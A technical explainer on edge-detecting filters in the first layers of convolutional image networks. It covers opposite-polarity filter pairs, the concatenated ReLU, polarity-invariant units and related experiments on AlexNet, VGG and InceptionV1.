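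In the Toolbox's network, the filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time across an image 227 pixels wide. If the mug covers pixel columns 80 to 159, counting from 0, the filters straddle its left contour only at map columns 18 and 19, and its right contour only at columns 38 and 39. Each contour therefore produces a vertical band two responses wide, and the bands are 20 columns apart. Moving the mug 4 pixels to the right shifts both bands by exactly one column. Moving it only 1 pixel to the right changes the strength of the responses and widens each band to three columns, because the filters at columns 20 and 40 now also include one column of pixels to the left of a contour.

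### Lines, shadows, shading and texture

A thin bright line makes both detectors in a vertical pair respond, one on each side of it. When the line is narrower than half the filter, the responses are weaker than for a single edge. The eight-weight edge filter from the previous section, (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), gives 40 for a step of 10. A line 2 pixels wide that is 10 brighter than its surroundings gives at most 20, when it lies entirely under the positive weights. When the line is in the middle of the filter, one pixel falls under a positive weight and the other under a negative weight, so the response is 0. An even filter with a light stripe at its centre suits such a line better.

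Shadows can produce stronger responses than objects. Suppose a lamp on the left throws the mug's shadow onto the wall to its right and halves the light there, and pixel values are proportional to light. The row now goes from 50 on the mug to 100 in the shadow and 200 on the open wall. The dark-to-light detector gives 150 at the mug's right contour, down from 450 without the shadow, and 300 at the far edge of the shadow, where there is no object. If that edge crosses a dark poster with a brightness of 40, halving the light produces a step of only 20 and a response of 60. The response depends on the difference in brightness, so it varies fivefold along the same shadow edge. Blur also weakens the response. If the step from 100 to 200 is spread over ten pixels, brightness rises by 10 per pixel and the small filter's response drops from 300 to 60.

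Smooth shading also produces a response. The surface of a round mug may darken by 1 per pixel from left to right. Ng's filter gives 6 there, which is negligible next to 450, but a wider filter collects more of the change. The eight-weight filter gives 16, the same as for a sharp step of 4. One value from the activation map can't show which of the two caused it, but they look different across the map, where a step produces a narrow band and a steady ramp produces an even response over the whole shaded area.

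In dense texture, such as a knitted sleeve, one filter window may contain several edges of both polarities. Their contributions partly cancel, and the remainder depends on how the threads line up with the weights. The maps of an opposite pair then show scattered spots at different positions instead of continuous contours. Filters with narrow stripes can match the threads better, but their responses to ordinary photographs are usually small. Yosinski and colleagues measured average responses after the ReLU over all positions in the ImageNet validation images and over four separately trained networks. The average was 90 for the five edge filters with the broadest patterns and 5.4 for the five with the finest. They attribute the difference to natural images having much more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones.

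A response of 20 is therefore weak for a broad filter but strong for a fine one. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the second layer may need larger weights on the fine filters for both kinds to have a similar effect. They say this might explain why images made by maximising a unit's response tend to fill with fine detail, but that it needs more study.

### One contour in two maps

An object can also be darker than one part of its background and lighter than another. Suppose the upper half of a grey mug (brightness 120) is in front of a white wall (200) and the lower half is in front of a dark cupboard (40). Along the mug's left edge, brightness falls from 200 to 120 in the upper half and rises from 40 to 120 in the lower half. The small filters give 240 in both places, but in different maps. The light-to-dark map contains the upper left and lower right edges of the mug, and the dark-to-light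 map contains the lower left and upper right. If the background instead darkens gradually, it matches the mug's brightness at some point, and both detectors give 0 there even though the mug's edge continues.

Menke uses the same kind of switch to explain a visual illusion that Takahashi discovered. When a smooth wavy line on a grey background switches between darker and lighter than the background at each peak and trough, people see a zigzag with sharp corners. The line looks smooth on a white background, where all of it is darker than the background, and on a black one, where all of it is lighter. In Menke's model, the connections in the visual cortex that join neighbouring pieces of a contour link only cells of the same polarity, so the contour breaks wherever the polarity reverses. A second mechanism, narrow orientation tuning at moderate contrast, straightens the pieces between the breaks.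 This is a mathematical model of the brain, and AlexNet has no such sideways connections within its first layer, but a filter in its second layer can join the pieces by putting positive weights on the maps for both polarities.

### Strong and tilted, or weak and aligned

A linear filter's response depends on both the strength of a brightness change and its direction, so a large response from an edge detector doesn't necessarily mean an edge at the filter's preferred orientation. On a ramp of slope g at an angle δ from the preferred direction, Ng's filter gives a response of magnitude 6g · cos δ. A slope of 1 at 0 degrees gives 6, and so does a slope of 2 at 60 degrees, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. A sharp, perfectly aligned step of 2 also gives 6.

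Narrower tuning reduces this ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. Menke models the linear response of a cell in the visual cortex as

L = c · cos δ · exp(−δ² / 2σ²)

where c is the contrast and σ is about 17 degrees. At 20 degrees off, the response is about 47 per cent of its maximum, so an edge with a contrast of 0.43 tilted by 20 degrees gives the same value as an aligned edge with a contrast of 0.2. At 60 degrees the response is about a thousandth of its maximum, so confusion with an edge at that angle is practically impossible.

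A second filter at right angles to the first distinguishes the two slopes in the example. Its response is 6g · sin δ, so the slope of 1 gives the pair of values (6, 0) and the slope of 2 gives (6, 10.4). Each pair is proportional to the gradient, so it gives both the strength and the angle of the change. With a ReLU after each filter, this takes four filters, one opposite pair for each direction.

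### Le and Kayal's objection

Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that a first convolutional layer cannot represent edges properly. They start from a textbook definition of an edge as a place where intensity varies rapidly. This definition doesn't depend on how bright the two sides are, which colour channel changes or which side is lighter, so they think a true edge detector should ignore all three.

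A linear filter can't respond above a threshold to both a light-to-dark patch and the same patch with its light and dark sides exchanged, yet stay below it for a flat grey patch. The flat patch is the average of the two edge patches, so the filter's response to it is the average of its responses to them. If both edge responses exceed the threshold, the response to the flat patch must exceed it too. A ReLU does not help, since it never reverses the order of two responses.

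Le and Kayal make the argument with 5×5 colour patches. For each patch, they take three numbers, the differences in average red, green and blue between its two halves. Random noise gives values close to zero, so more than 99.7 per cent of noise patches fall inside a small box around the origin. Edges with random colours lie outside the box in every direction, because each colour may rise or fall across the edge. A single filter with a threshold divides this space with a plane, which cannot put the box on one side and all the edges around it on the other.

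They then trained small networks to separate diagonal edges of random colours from noise, repeating each experiment 25 times. After 1,000 updates, a single filter had an accuracy of 50.2 per cent, no better than guessing. A network with a hidden ReLU layer and an output unit that combined its responses reached 92.0 per cent with one filter, 98.5 with two and 99.9 with three.

Le and Kayal also tested VGG-16, a deep network with 3×3 filters that others had trained on photographs (ImageNet according to the paper's text, CIFAR-10 according to a table caption). For each of eight orientations, they looked for the unit that best separated edges from noise and set its threshold using the test images, so the results are upper limits. The best units reached about 56 per cent in the first layer and 60 to 63 per cent in the second. In the third layer, the best reached 87 to 98 per cent, depending on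 the orientation.

Besides linearity, the small filter size may also be a cause of the low first-layer figure. A 3×3 window contains so few pixels that random noise often looks like an edge in it. For noise, the difference between the averages of the left and right columns has a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the 0.12 that Le and Kayal calculate for a 5×5 patch. AlexNet's 11×11 filters average over many more pixels, so the VGG-16 result may not apply to them.

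### Units that ignore polarity

As a remedy, Le and Kayal designed a first-layer unit with the response

o = b + Σ_c α_c · | w · (p_c − p̄_c) |

Here p_c is the patch in colour channel c and p̄_c is its mean. The same weights w apply to all three channels, and the positive number α_c sets how much channel c counts. Subtracting the mean removes the absolute brightness. Taking the absolute value before adding the channels removes the direction of change and stops the channels from cancelling. For example, if red falls by 10 and blue rises by 10 across a vertical edge while green stays the same, an ordinary filter with Ng's weights in every channel gives 30 + 0 − 30 = 0. The new unit, with each α_c set to 1, gives 30 + 0 + 30 = 60.

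Le and Kayal put these units into the first layer of a version of VGG, which they trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories), and a version of ResNet, which they trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 categories). They also trained some of the networks on colour-shifted images. They then tested the networks on ordinary photographs, photographic negatives and images with shifted colours. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over ten runs.

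| Network | Photographs | Negatives | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
| VGG, new units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| VGG, colour-shifted training | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| VGG, both | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet | 52.4 | 11.6 | 31.0 |
| ResNet, new units | 44.1 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| ResNet, colour-shifted training | 48.6 | 19.7 | 46.7 |
| ResNet, both | 42.3 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

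The large improvement on negatives follows almost directly from the design. A negative swaps light and dark in every channel, which reverses the sign of each channel's response, and the absolute value then removes the sign. On CIFAR-10, turning an image into its negative changed the new units' output by about one part in ten million. Shifted colours are a harder test, and the units alone helped less than training on colour-shifted images did. The units also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs in every comparison, by 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points.

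The new units were also not consistently better than the second layer of an ordinary network at separating edges from noise. They scored 86.9 per cent against 84.8 on CIFAR-10, but 81.3 against 86.9 on Tiny ImageNet. Their responses varied less from one random colouring of an edge to another, and this stability correlated very strongly with robustness to negatives. However, the absolute value produces both the stability and the robustness, so the correlation is weak evidence that better edge detection in general makes networks more robust.

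### What a layer of filters can represent

No network has to rely on one filter at a time, which is the obvious reply to Le and Kayal. Their own experiment supports this, since three ordinary filters and an output unit solved the task almost perfectly. The output unit received only the first layer's maps, so those maps must have contained the necessary information. Similarly, the third layer of VGG-16 could separate edges from noise only by using what the first layer had passed on.

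Other work also relies on combinations of simple filters. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) describes a network that uses only 16 fixed 3×3 edge filters, so training can change only how the network combines their outputs. Some of the 16 are sign-flipped copies of others, and together they span only eight dimensions. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) measures the symmetry of pictures from the responses of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters and reports that such scores predict people's judgements of symmetry with high accuracy.

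Le and Kayal's proof therefore holds for a single filter but not for a whole layer. It also depends on their definition of a detector, which has to ignore polarity. A light-to-dark detector fails this test because it preserves which side is lighter, and later layers may need that information. Still, the objection to the name is sound. A first-layer filter measures how much brightness or colour changes in one direction within a small window, and a large value may come from a mug, its shadow or a strong edge at the wrong angle. Having enough filters also doesn't guarantee clean edge detection in later layers. In VGG-16, only 18 per cent of the units Le and Kayal tested separated edges of some orientation from noise with at least 75 per cent accuracy.

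Le and Kayal's networks also provide some evidence about why opposite filters occur. In the first layer of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, they found two filters for the same diagonal edge, one with deep orange next to light blue and the other with light orange next to deep blue. They also found two filters with opposite transitions for the other diagonal. In a network with the new units, they found only one copy of each shape. They compared just one network of each kind, by eye, but the result fits the explanation based on the ReLU. A unit that takes the absolute value already responds to both polarities, so a second filter with the opposite signs would add nothing.

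## Concatenated ReLU: measuring opposite pairs and building them in

Le and Kayal found opposite pairs of filters by looking at the first layers of two small networks. Shang, Sohn and colleagues had already measured such pairs in AlexNet in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016). They attributed the pairs to the ReLU and tested this by replacing it with the concatenated ReLU (CReLU), which gives every filter a separate output for each polarity. If this explanation is right, a network with CReLU should not need opposite filters.

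### Pairing similarity

Shang and colleagues first divide each filter's weights by its norm, so that every filter has length 1 and only its pattern matters. Multiplying two such filters weight by weight and adding up the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. For each filter, they then look for the filter in the same layer with the lowest cosine and call it the pairing filter. The lowest cosine itself is the pairing similarity:

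μᵢ = minⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Ng's light-to-dark filter, with (1, 0, −1) in each row, has a cosine of −6/(√6 · √6) = −1 with its negative. Its cosine with the filter for horizontal edges is 0, and its cosine with a dark-to-light filter halfway between vertical and horizontal is −0.71.

Shang and colleagues drew each of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters beside its pairing filter, and the two looked strikingly opposite. A histogram of the 96 similarities is centred clearly below zero. The centre moves gradually towards zero in later layers, up to conv5, the last convolutional layer.

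The histogram shows a general tendency, and a filter's typical partner is only approximately its negative. For example, two Gabor filters with several stripes still have a cosine of −0.87 when their phases differ by 150 degrees and they are otherwise identical. The relation also doesn't have to be mutual, since filter A may be most opposed to B while B is most opposed to C, so Shang and colleagues refer to "pairs or groups" of filters.

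The measure can also miss a pair. The rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1) detect opposite edges, but their cosine is 0 because their nonzero weights don't overlap. At a stride of 1, their activation maps before the ReLU would be exact negatives, shifted by two pixels.

Pairs also occur outside AlexNet. Bertoni and colleagues recorded the orientations of their odd filters over 360 degrees instead of 180, because some shared an orientation but had their light and dark sides swapped.

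### What chance would give

Pairing similarity is the lowest of many cosines, so it is negative even for random filters. Shang and colleagues therefore drew random filters from a normal distribution and plotted their similarities in the same histograms.

If AlexNet's conv1 filters were random, the cosine between each filter and its most opposed partner would average about −0.13. The cosine between two random filters with n weights averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.052 for AlexNet's 363 weights. Each filter has 95 possible partners, and the lowest of 95 normally distributed values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The estimate is consistent with the slightly negative centre that Shang and colleagues found for random filters.

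In conv2, with 256 filters of 1,200 weights each, the same calculation gives a chance level of about −0.08, so part of the movement towards zero in later layers comes from the change in chance level. AlexNet's conv2 filters are also split between two graphics cards, and the filters on each card receive different maps. A cosine between filters on different cards therefore compares weights that apply to different inputs.

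A harder problem is that random filters look like noise, whereas most of AlexNet's filters are smooth. Neighbouring weights in a smooth filter are similar, so the filter has far fewer than 363 independent numbers. If it had 20, the lowest of 95 cosines would be about −0.5 by chance.

Shared orientations have a similar effect. Suppose four other filters have the same orientation, frequency and position as a given filter, and all the phases are random. The probability that at least one of the four is within 30 degrees of the opposite phase is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52 per cent. With eight such filters it is 77 per cent. A layer with many similar edge detectors would therefore contain a good number of near-opposites even if training did not favor them. Either this effect or an effect of the ReLU could produce the AlexNet histograms, so testing the ReLU explanation requires changing the ReLU.

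### Why a ReLU would produce pairs

A ReLU discards negative responses, so an AlexNet-style network that needs both polarities of an edge has to learn the same pattern twice, using 363 weights each time. Shang and colleagues call this redundancy, because the weights of one filter determine those of the other. One filter is enough for both polarities when responses keep their sign, as the coefficients in sparse coding can.

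*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) makes part of this argument exact. It proves that a ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n outputs to preserve all information, meaning that no two inputs produce the same outputs.

This is because a positive output gives the exact value of one weighted sum, while an output of zero shows only that the sum wasn't positive. To determine an input x, the layer needs n filters with independent weights that respond positively to it. It needs another n for −x, the same image with light and dark exchanged, because no filter without a bias responds positively to both. With exactly 2n outputs, the filters must form n opposite pairs, although the two filters in a pair can differ in norm. Random weights need many more outputs. In large layers, they almost certainly lose information at 3.3 outputs per input, and Puthawala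 and colleagues could guarantee that they preserve it only at 10.5 or more.

AlexNet's first layer has slightly too few outputs to preserve all the information in its input. An input of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 numbers, so the layer would need at least twice as many outputs, or 309,174, but it has 290,400. Some different inputs must therefore produce identical outputs. These inputs may look nothing like photographs, and a classifier can discard information that doesn't affect the label. The theorem shows that a ReLU layer needs the fewest outputs to preserve all the information when its filters come in opposite pairs, but not that training will find such pairs.

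A second polarity can greatly increase a small network's error. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) trained a network with one filter, a ReLU and a single linear output to measure the radius of a disc at the centre of a noisy image. When every disc was lighter than its background, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.68 pixels in an image 32 pixels wide. When some discs were lighter and others darker, the error was 2.62 pixels, and for many images the network gave the average radius.

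Dagès and colleagues worked out the reason using a one-dimensional version of the problem, a light band on a dark background. Their edge filter gives a positive peak at the band's left side and a negative peak at its right, and both grow with contrast. With a small positive bias, the ReLU turns the negative peak into a dip to zero that has the same depth at every contrast. The output can then calculate the radius from the dip's position, using only the right half of the signal. If the band is dark, the dip moves to the unused left half and the contrast-dependent peak moves to the right.

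Adding filters helped only partly, because with both polarities present the error was still 1.77 pixels with 4 filters and 1.75 with 16, more than twice the error for light discs alone. Adding an exact opposite filter wouldn't solve the one-dimensional problem either. For a light band, the linear output would have to cancel the two contrast-dependent peaks, but the same weights would also cancel the two dips it needs for a dark band. Dagès and colleagues show that one filter is enough for both polarities if the network uses a sigmoid, which levels off at both ends, instead of a ReLU. Part of the difficulty in this task is therefore removing the effect of contrast, which opposite filters alone don't do.

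### Both signs from one filter

CReLU keeps the negative half of each response as a second output:

CReLU(z) = (max(0, z), max(0, −z))

The two outputs are the same as those of an exact opposite-polarity pair with ReLUs, but the network stores only one set of weights.

The first output minus the second equals z, as with such a pair, so none of the linear response is lost. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same decomposition in its mathematical analysis and cites the pairs in trained networks as a reason to assume filters of both signs.

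One can therefore partly reconstruct an image from CReLU outputs without training. This subtraction recovers the weighted sums, and the resulting linear equations can then be solved with a standard matrix operation, the pseudoinverse. Shang and colleagues proved that this method recovers exactly the part of the input that the filters can represent as a sum of shifted copies of themselves. They also used this method to reconstruct a recognisable photograph from each of the first four layers of an ImageNet network.

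Max pooling removes most of this benefit. In a CIFAR-10 network, Shang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the input to the second layer from that layer's pooled outputs. The norm of the reconstruction error was 0.92 times that of the input, compared with 0.99 for random filters.

Other researchers proposed similar schemes at about the same time, under the names MaxMin, ON/OFF ReLU and antirectifier. Shang and colleagues connected the idea to the pairs in AlexNet and tested it on large networks.

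### The ImageNet test

The main test used a network of twelve convolutional layers based on the all-convolutional design from *Striving for Simplicity*. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels with a stride of 4, like AlexNet's. Shang and colleagues replaced the ReLU with CReLU in the first four layers, trained the network on ImageNet and measured the pairing similarities again. In all four layers, the histogram now matched the one for random filters, so the opposite pairs had disappeared.

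This result is the strongest evidence for the ReLU explanation. If opposite filters arose only because many filters share an orientation and have random phases, they should also have appeared with CReLU. Under CReLU, an exact opposite filter produces the same two maps in reverse order, so it adds no information.

However, Shang and colleagues compared the new histograms with those of AlexNet, which has a different architecture, rather than with those of the same all-convolutional network with ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* reported that Gabor filters appeared only in the third layer of such a network, so some of the difference in conv1 could come from the architecture.

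CReLU also improved accuracy. The next table gives error rates on ImageNet's validation images. It also includes absolute values as another alternative to the ReLU. The error rates in the last column come from averaging the network's predictions over ten crops of each image, including mirror images.

| Activation | Layers changed | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Top-1 error, ten crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
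| ReLU | none | 41.81% | 19.74% | 38.03% |
| CReLU | 1–4 | 39.82% | 18.28% | 36.20% |
| CReLU | 1–7 | 39.97% | 18.33% | 36.53% |
| CReLU | 1–9 | 40.15% | 18.58% | 36.50% |
| CReLU, half the filters in changed layers | 1, 4 and 7 | 40.45% | 18.58% | 35.70% |
| CReLU, half the filters in changed layers | all | 40.93% | 19.39% | 37.28% |
| Absolute value | 1–4 | 41.12% | 19.25% | 37.32% |
| Absolute value | 1–7 | 42.36% | 20.05% | 38.21% |
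| Absolute value | 1–9 | 43.33% | 21.05% | 39.70% |

Using CReLU in the first four layers reduced top-1 error by two percentage points. Extending it to more layers gave no further improvement. This fits the weaker pairing in AlexNet's later layers, because a layer whose filters rarely have opposites gains less from a second output per filter.

Some of the two-point gain may have other causes. CReLU doubles the number of maps that the next layer receives, so the improved network had 10.1 million weights instead of 9.4 million. The ReLU baseline was also slightly worse than the 41.2 per cent its inventors had reported, and against that figure the gain is 1.4 points. Size can't explain the whole gain, because the network with CReLU in every layer and half the filters beat the baseline with only 4.7 million weights. However, Shang and colleagues trained the half-size versions with a different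 optimisation method and for more than twice as many passes through the data.

### Half the filters

If a ReLU network uses two filters for each pattern, a CReLU network should need only half as many. Shang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Their ReLU network had 96 filters in its first layer. The half-size CReLU network had 48, which also produce 96 maps. Halving the filters throughout the network also halves the number of weights, because there are half as many filters and each later filter still receives as many maps as before. The table gives the average test error of ten networks of each kind.

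| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.4 million | 10.20% | 38.52% |
| ReLU, twice the filters | 5.6 million | 9.87% | 36.73% |
| Absolute value | 1.4 million | 10.26% | 37.24% |
| CReLU | 2.8 million | 9.39% | 33.76% |
| CReLU, half the filters | 0.7 million | 9.44% | 36.20% |

The half-size CReLU network had lower errors on both collections than the ReLU network, and even than the ReLU network with eight times as many weights. Evidently, building in a sign-reversed copy of each filter helped more than letting the network learn a second filter freely. These networks used CReLU in all but the last convolutional layer, so the result isn't specific to edge detectors.

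In a deeper network modelled on VGG, Shang and colleagues used CReLU only in the first layer, conv1, replacing 64 filters and a ReLU with 32 filters and CReLU. The average error fell from 6.90 to 6.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 30.27 to 28.43 per cent on CIFAR-100. They also reduced dropout after this layer from 0.3 to 0.1 (dropout sets a random share of outputs to zero during training), so the improvement may not be due to CReLU alone. Still, halving the number of first-layer filters did not increase the error when CReLU kept both the positive and negative responses of the remaining filters.

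CReLU also reduced overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training images much better than new ones. In single runs on CIFAR-10, the ReLU network had errors of 1.09 per cent on training images and 9.17 per cent on test images. The full-size CReLU network had errors of 4.23 and 8.43 per cent, although it had twice as many weights. Shang and colleagues suggest that preserving both polarities makes the training images harder to fit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this effect rather than from extra information about edges.

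### Whether later layers use the polarity

Preserving the polarity is useful only if later layers treat the two directions differently. This can be tested with absolute-value rectification, which removes the polarity by replacing z with |z|. A CReLU network can do everything an absolute-value network does, because |z| is the sum of the two CReLU outputs, and it can do more by giving the two outputs different weights.

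On ImageNet, using absolute values in the first four layers gave an error of 41.12 per cent, 0.7 points lower than with ReLUs but 1.3 points higher than with CReLU. Discarding the polarity of every response was therefore no worse than discarding half of the responses, and keeping both polarities separate was better than either. The CReLU network also passed on twice as many maps, so the 1.3-point difference probably overstates the benefit of keeping polarity alone.

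The CIFAR results are less consistent. Absolute values did worse than CReLU on average, but in single runs on CIFAR-10 they had the lowest error, 8.32 per cent. Absolute values did more damage in later layers. Using them in the first nine layers of the ImageNet network raised the error to 43.33 per cent, and they also greatly reduced accuracy in the VGG-style network.

The weights in the next layer provide more direct evidence. Suppose a second-layer unit multiplies a filter's positive output by a and its negative output by b. Their combined contribution is

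a · max(0, z) + b · max(0, −z) = ½(a − b) · z + ½(a + b) · |z|

If a = b, only |z| remains, and the unit's response doesn't depend on polarity. If a = −b, only z remains, so reversing the polarity reverses the sign of the response. Other values of a and b give a mixture of |z| and z.

Shang and colleagues compared these outgoing weights in an ImageNet network with CReLU in its first seven layers. The second layer has 1×1 filters, so each first-layer output has 96 outgoing weights, one for each second-layer unit. The weights of a filter's positive and negative outputs had an average correlation of 0.372, compared with 0.165 for outputs of different filters. If the second layer responded the same way to both polarities, the correlation for pairs would be 1.

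The second layer therefore distinguishes light-to-dark from dark-to-light edges, but treats them a little more alike than unrelated patterns. If the two sets of weights are equally large, a correlation of 0.372 means that |z| accounts for about 69 per cent of the squared weight in the formula and z for 31 per cent. This assumes that Shang and colleagues averaged signed correlations, which the paper doesn't specify. The positive average for unrelated outputs suggests that they may have averaged magnitudes instead, in which case the shares are unknown. The correlations vary a lot between filters, with a standard deviation of 0.372, so some filters may come close to one of the extremes. In the other six layers, the average for pairs ranged from 0.131 to 0.462 and was always higher than for unrelated outputs.

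Shang and colleagues also reported that CReLU filters respond more consistently than ReLU filters when an image is mirrored, rotated by 15 degrees or shifted. This measurement favours CReLU because they used the absolute value of its responses, so an edge that changed from light-to-dark to dark-to-light still counted as the same response in a CReLU network, but not in a ReLU network.

They concluded that deep networks need both the size and the sign of a response. But Guth, Zarka and Mallat later found, in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, that a network can match ResNet-18 on ImageNet while discarding phase, and with it polarity. Networks that preserved the phase and only reduced the size of the responses were significantly less accurate.

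The two results are compatible because the networks discard the sign in different ways. Guth and colleagues used complex wavelets, which combine the responses of an even filter, e, and an odd filter, o, into a single strength, √(e² + o²). As an edge moves a short distance across the window, one response rises while the other falls, so the strength changes little. The absolute value of a single filter's response, by contrast, drops to zero wherever the response changes sign. The weaker results for absolute values may therefore come from these drops as well as from the missing polarity.

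### Leaky and smooth activations

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative responses by a small number, the slope, instead of setting them to zero. Puthawala and colleagues point out that a layer with this activation can preserve all information without doubling its outputs, so it doesn't need opposite pairs, although recovering the input becomes unreliable when the slope is close to zero. If the ReLU explanation is right, a network with a large slope should therefore have fewer pairs.

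There seem to be no published measurements of pairing similarity in such networks. The closest evidence comes from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), in which a 14-layer ImageNet network learned the slope during training. The slope started at 0.25 in every layer. In conv1, which had 64 filters, it rose to 0.681 when all the filters shared one value, and to an average of 0.596 when each filter had its own. Most later layers ended with much smaller values, some below 0.1.

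With a slope of 0.681, Ng's filter gives 30 for a light-to-dark edge and −20.4 for a dark-to-light edge, where a ReLU would give 0. Its output is 0.84z + 0.16|z|, close to the linear response z. Kaiming He and colleagues noted that most of the conv1 filters were edge or texture detectors, and interpreted the large slope as an efficient way to use both signs when the number of filters is limited. Shang and colleagues use the same idea to explain the pairs. Learning the slopes in all the layers, not just the first, reduced the top-1 error from 33.82 to 32.64 per cent.

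A smooth activation gave a similar but weaker result. *Parametric Exponential Linear Unit for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a function that levels off at −a for strongly negative responses, where training sets the value of a. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a converged to about 0.5 in the first layer and close to zero in four other layers, which gave those four the shape of a ReLU. The first layer could have converged to that shape too, but it kept some negative output. Because that output levels off at about −0.5, it can't distinguish a strong reversed edge from a very strong one.

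Both results show that first layers tend to keep negative responses when training allows it, but not whether the filters then stop forming pairs. Checking this would require only the trained weights and the cosine calculation above.

### Pairs without a ReLU

One small network developed pairs without a ReLU. In *PupilNet*, Fuhl, Kasneci and colleagues (2016) trained networks to find the pupil in images from eye-tracking cameras. The first stage rates how likely each 24×24-pixel window is to be centred on the pupil. The version they examined has eight 5×5-pixel filters, most of which probably detect edges. They observed that the filters had developed in complementary pairs "to some extent". They identified three pairs and suggested that the remaining two filters might become a fourth if their weights developed further.

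PupilNet uses a sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any response into a number between 0 and 1. Strongly negative responses give outputs near 0, but different responses still give different outputs. Reversing all the signs of a filter, including its bias, changes the output from s(z) to 1 − s(z). PupilNet then averages the outputs in 4×4 blocks, and the reversed filter's average is still 1 minus the original's. An exact opposite filter would therefore give later layers no new information, so the need to preserve negative responses can't explain these pairs.

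The evidence is weak because Fuhl and colleagues judged eight filters by eye and didn't calculate cosines. By the same estimate as for AlexNet, eight random filters with 25 weights each would have an average pairing similarity of about −0.27. Random starting weights and only ten training passes through the data may account for some of the resemblance. PupilNet is still a reminder that opposite filters can arise for more than one reason.

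### Dale's constraint

Some researchers build opposite pairs into a network because neurons in the brain seem to require them. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and according to Dale's constraint, each neuron either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them. Ordinary artificial networks violate this constraint because one unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. Their training also sends both positive and negative error signals back through the layers.

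Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, replaced each unit with a small circuit that has an "on" and an "off" output. The circuit receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, neither of which can be negative. Each input excites its own output and suppresses the other one through an inhibitory neuron. When all these connections have a strength of 1, the outputs are

on = max(x₁ − x₂ − θ, 0) and off = max(x₂ − x₁ − θ, 0)

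where θ is a threshold. Abel and Ullman set θ to zero in their experiments, so the circuit calculates the CReLU of x₁ − x₂. Every connection has a fixed sign, but the difference between the two outputs can represent any positive or negative number. Error signals travel back through similar pairs, and each connection changes according to the activity of the neurons at its two ends. Abel and Ullman proved that this produces the same weight changes as ordinary training if the forward and backward connections match.

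They then examined two units in the second layer of a network trained on Tiny ImageNet. For each unit, they chose the eight test images that most strongly activated the on output and the eight that most strongly activated the off output. In one unit, the two outputs responded to opposite edge polarities, so they often marked different sides of the same object, as in the two maps for the mug. In the other unit, they responded to opposite contrasts in colour or between object and background. The circuit's design includes opposite filters, and training determined which patterns they detect, so these units aren't evidence that training produces pairs.

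On Tiny ImageNet, the on-off network averaged 42.31 per cent accuracy over five runs. An ordinary network with one ReLU unit in place of each circuit reached 35.58 per cent, and one with twice as many units, to match the number of outputs, reached 37.10 per cent. As with CReLU, pairs with built-in opposite signs worked better than the same number of independent filters.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the paired outputs rather than from the biological learning rule. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a network with paired outputs and no convolutions reached 56.5 per cent with that rule and 56.4 per cent with ordinary training. Standard ReLU networks reached 54.1 per cent with the same number of units and 55.5 per cent with twice as many. The learning rule also depended on the initial connections, and accuracy fell to 41.7 per cent when Abel and Ullman chose the forward and backward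 ones independently at random.

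## InceptionV1: how later units combine the two polarities

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, learned its opposite filters, whereas Abel and Ullman's circuits have opposite outputs by design. Some units in InceptionV1's second layer add the responses of a light-to-dark detector and its dark-to-light partner, so they respond to an edge whichever side is lighter.

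### The first layer, sorted by hand

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families of units that respond to similar things. They examined the weights, the photographs that activated each unit and images synthesised to activate it. They regarded some of the families as only convenient groupings.

The first layer, conv2d0, has 64 filters, each 7×7 pixels, with a stride of 2. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, count 28 Gabor filters in the OpenAI sorting, or 44 per cent of the layer. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of the OpenAI work, gives the combined share of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors as 85 per cent, which leaves a little over 40 per cent for colour contrast. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and a nearly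 complementary hue on the other.

The OpenAI team called these filters messy because they are less regular than the Gabor filters and colour detectors of other networks. They suspected this was because the error signal reached the early layers poorly during training, but could not check. InceptionV1 is older than batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses to a common average and spread during training. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show that a later version with batch normalisation has cleaner first-layer filters, and they think batch normalisation is the likely reason.

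The OpenAI team also observed that Gabor filters almost always come with a negative version, in InceptionV1 and in other vision networks. They gave no figures for this, but it agrees with the cosine similarities that Shang and colleagues measured between paired filters in AlexNet.

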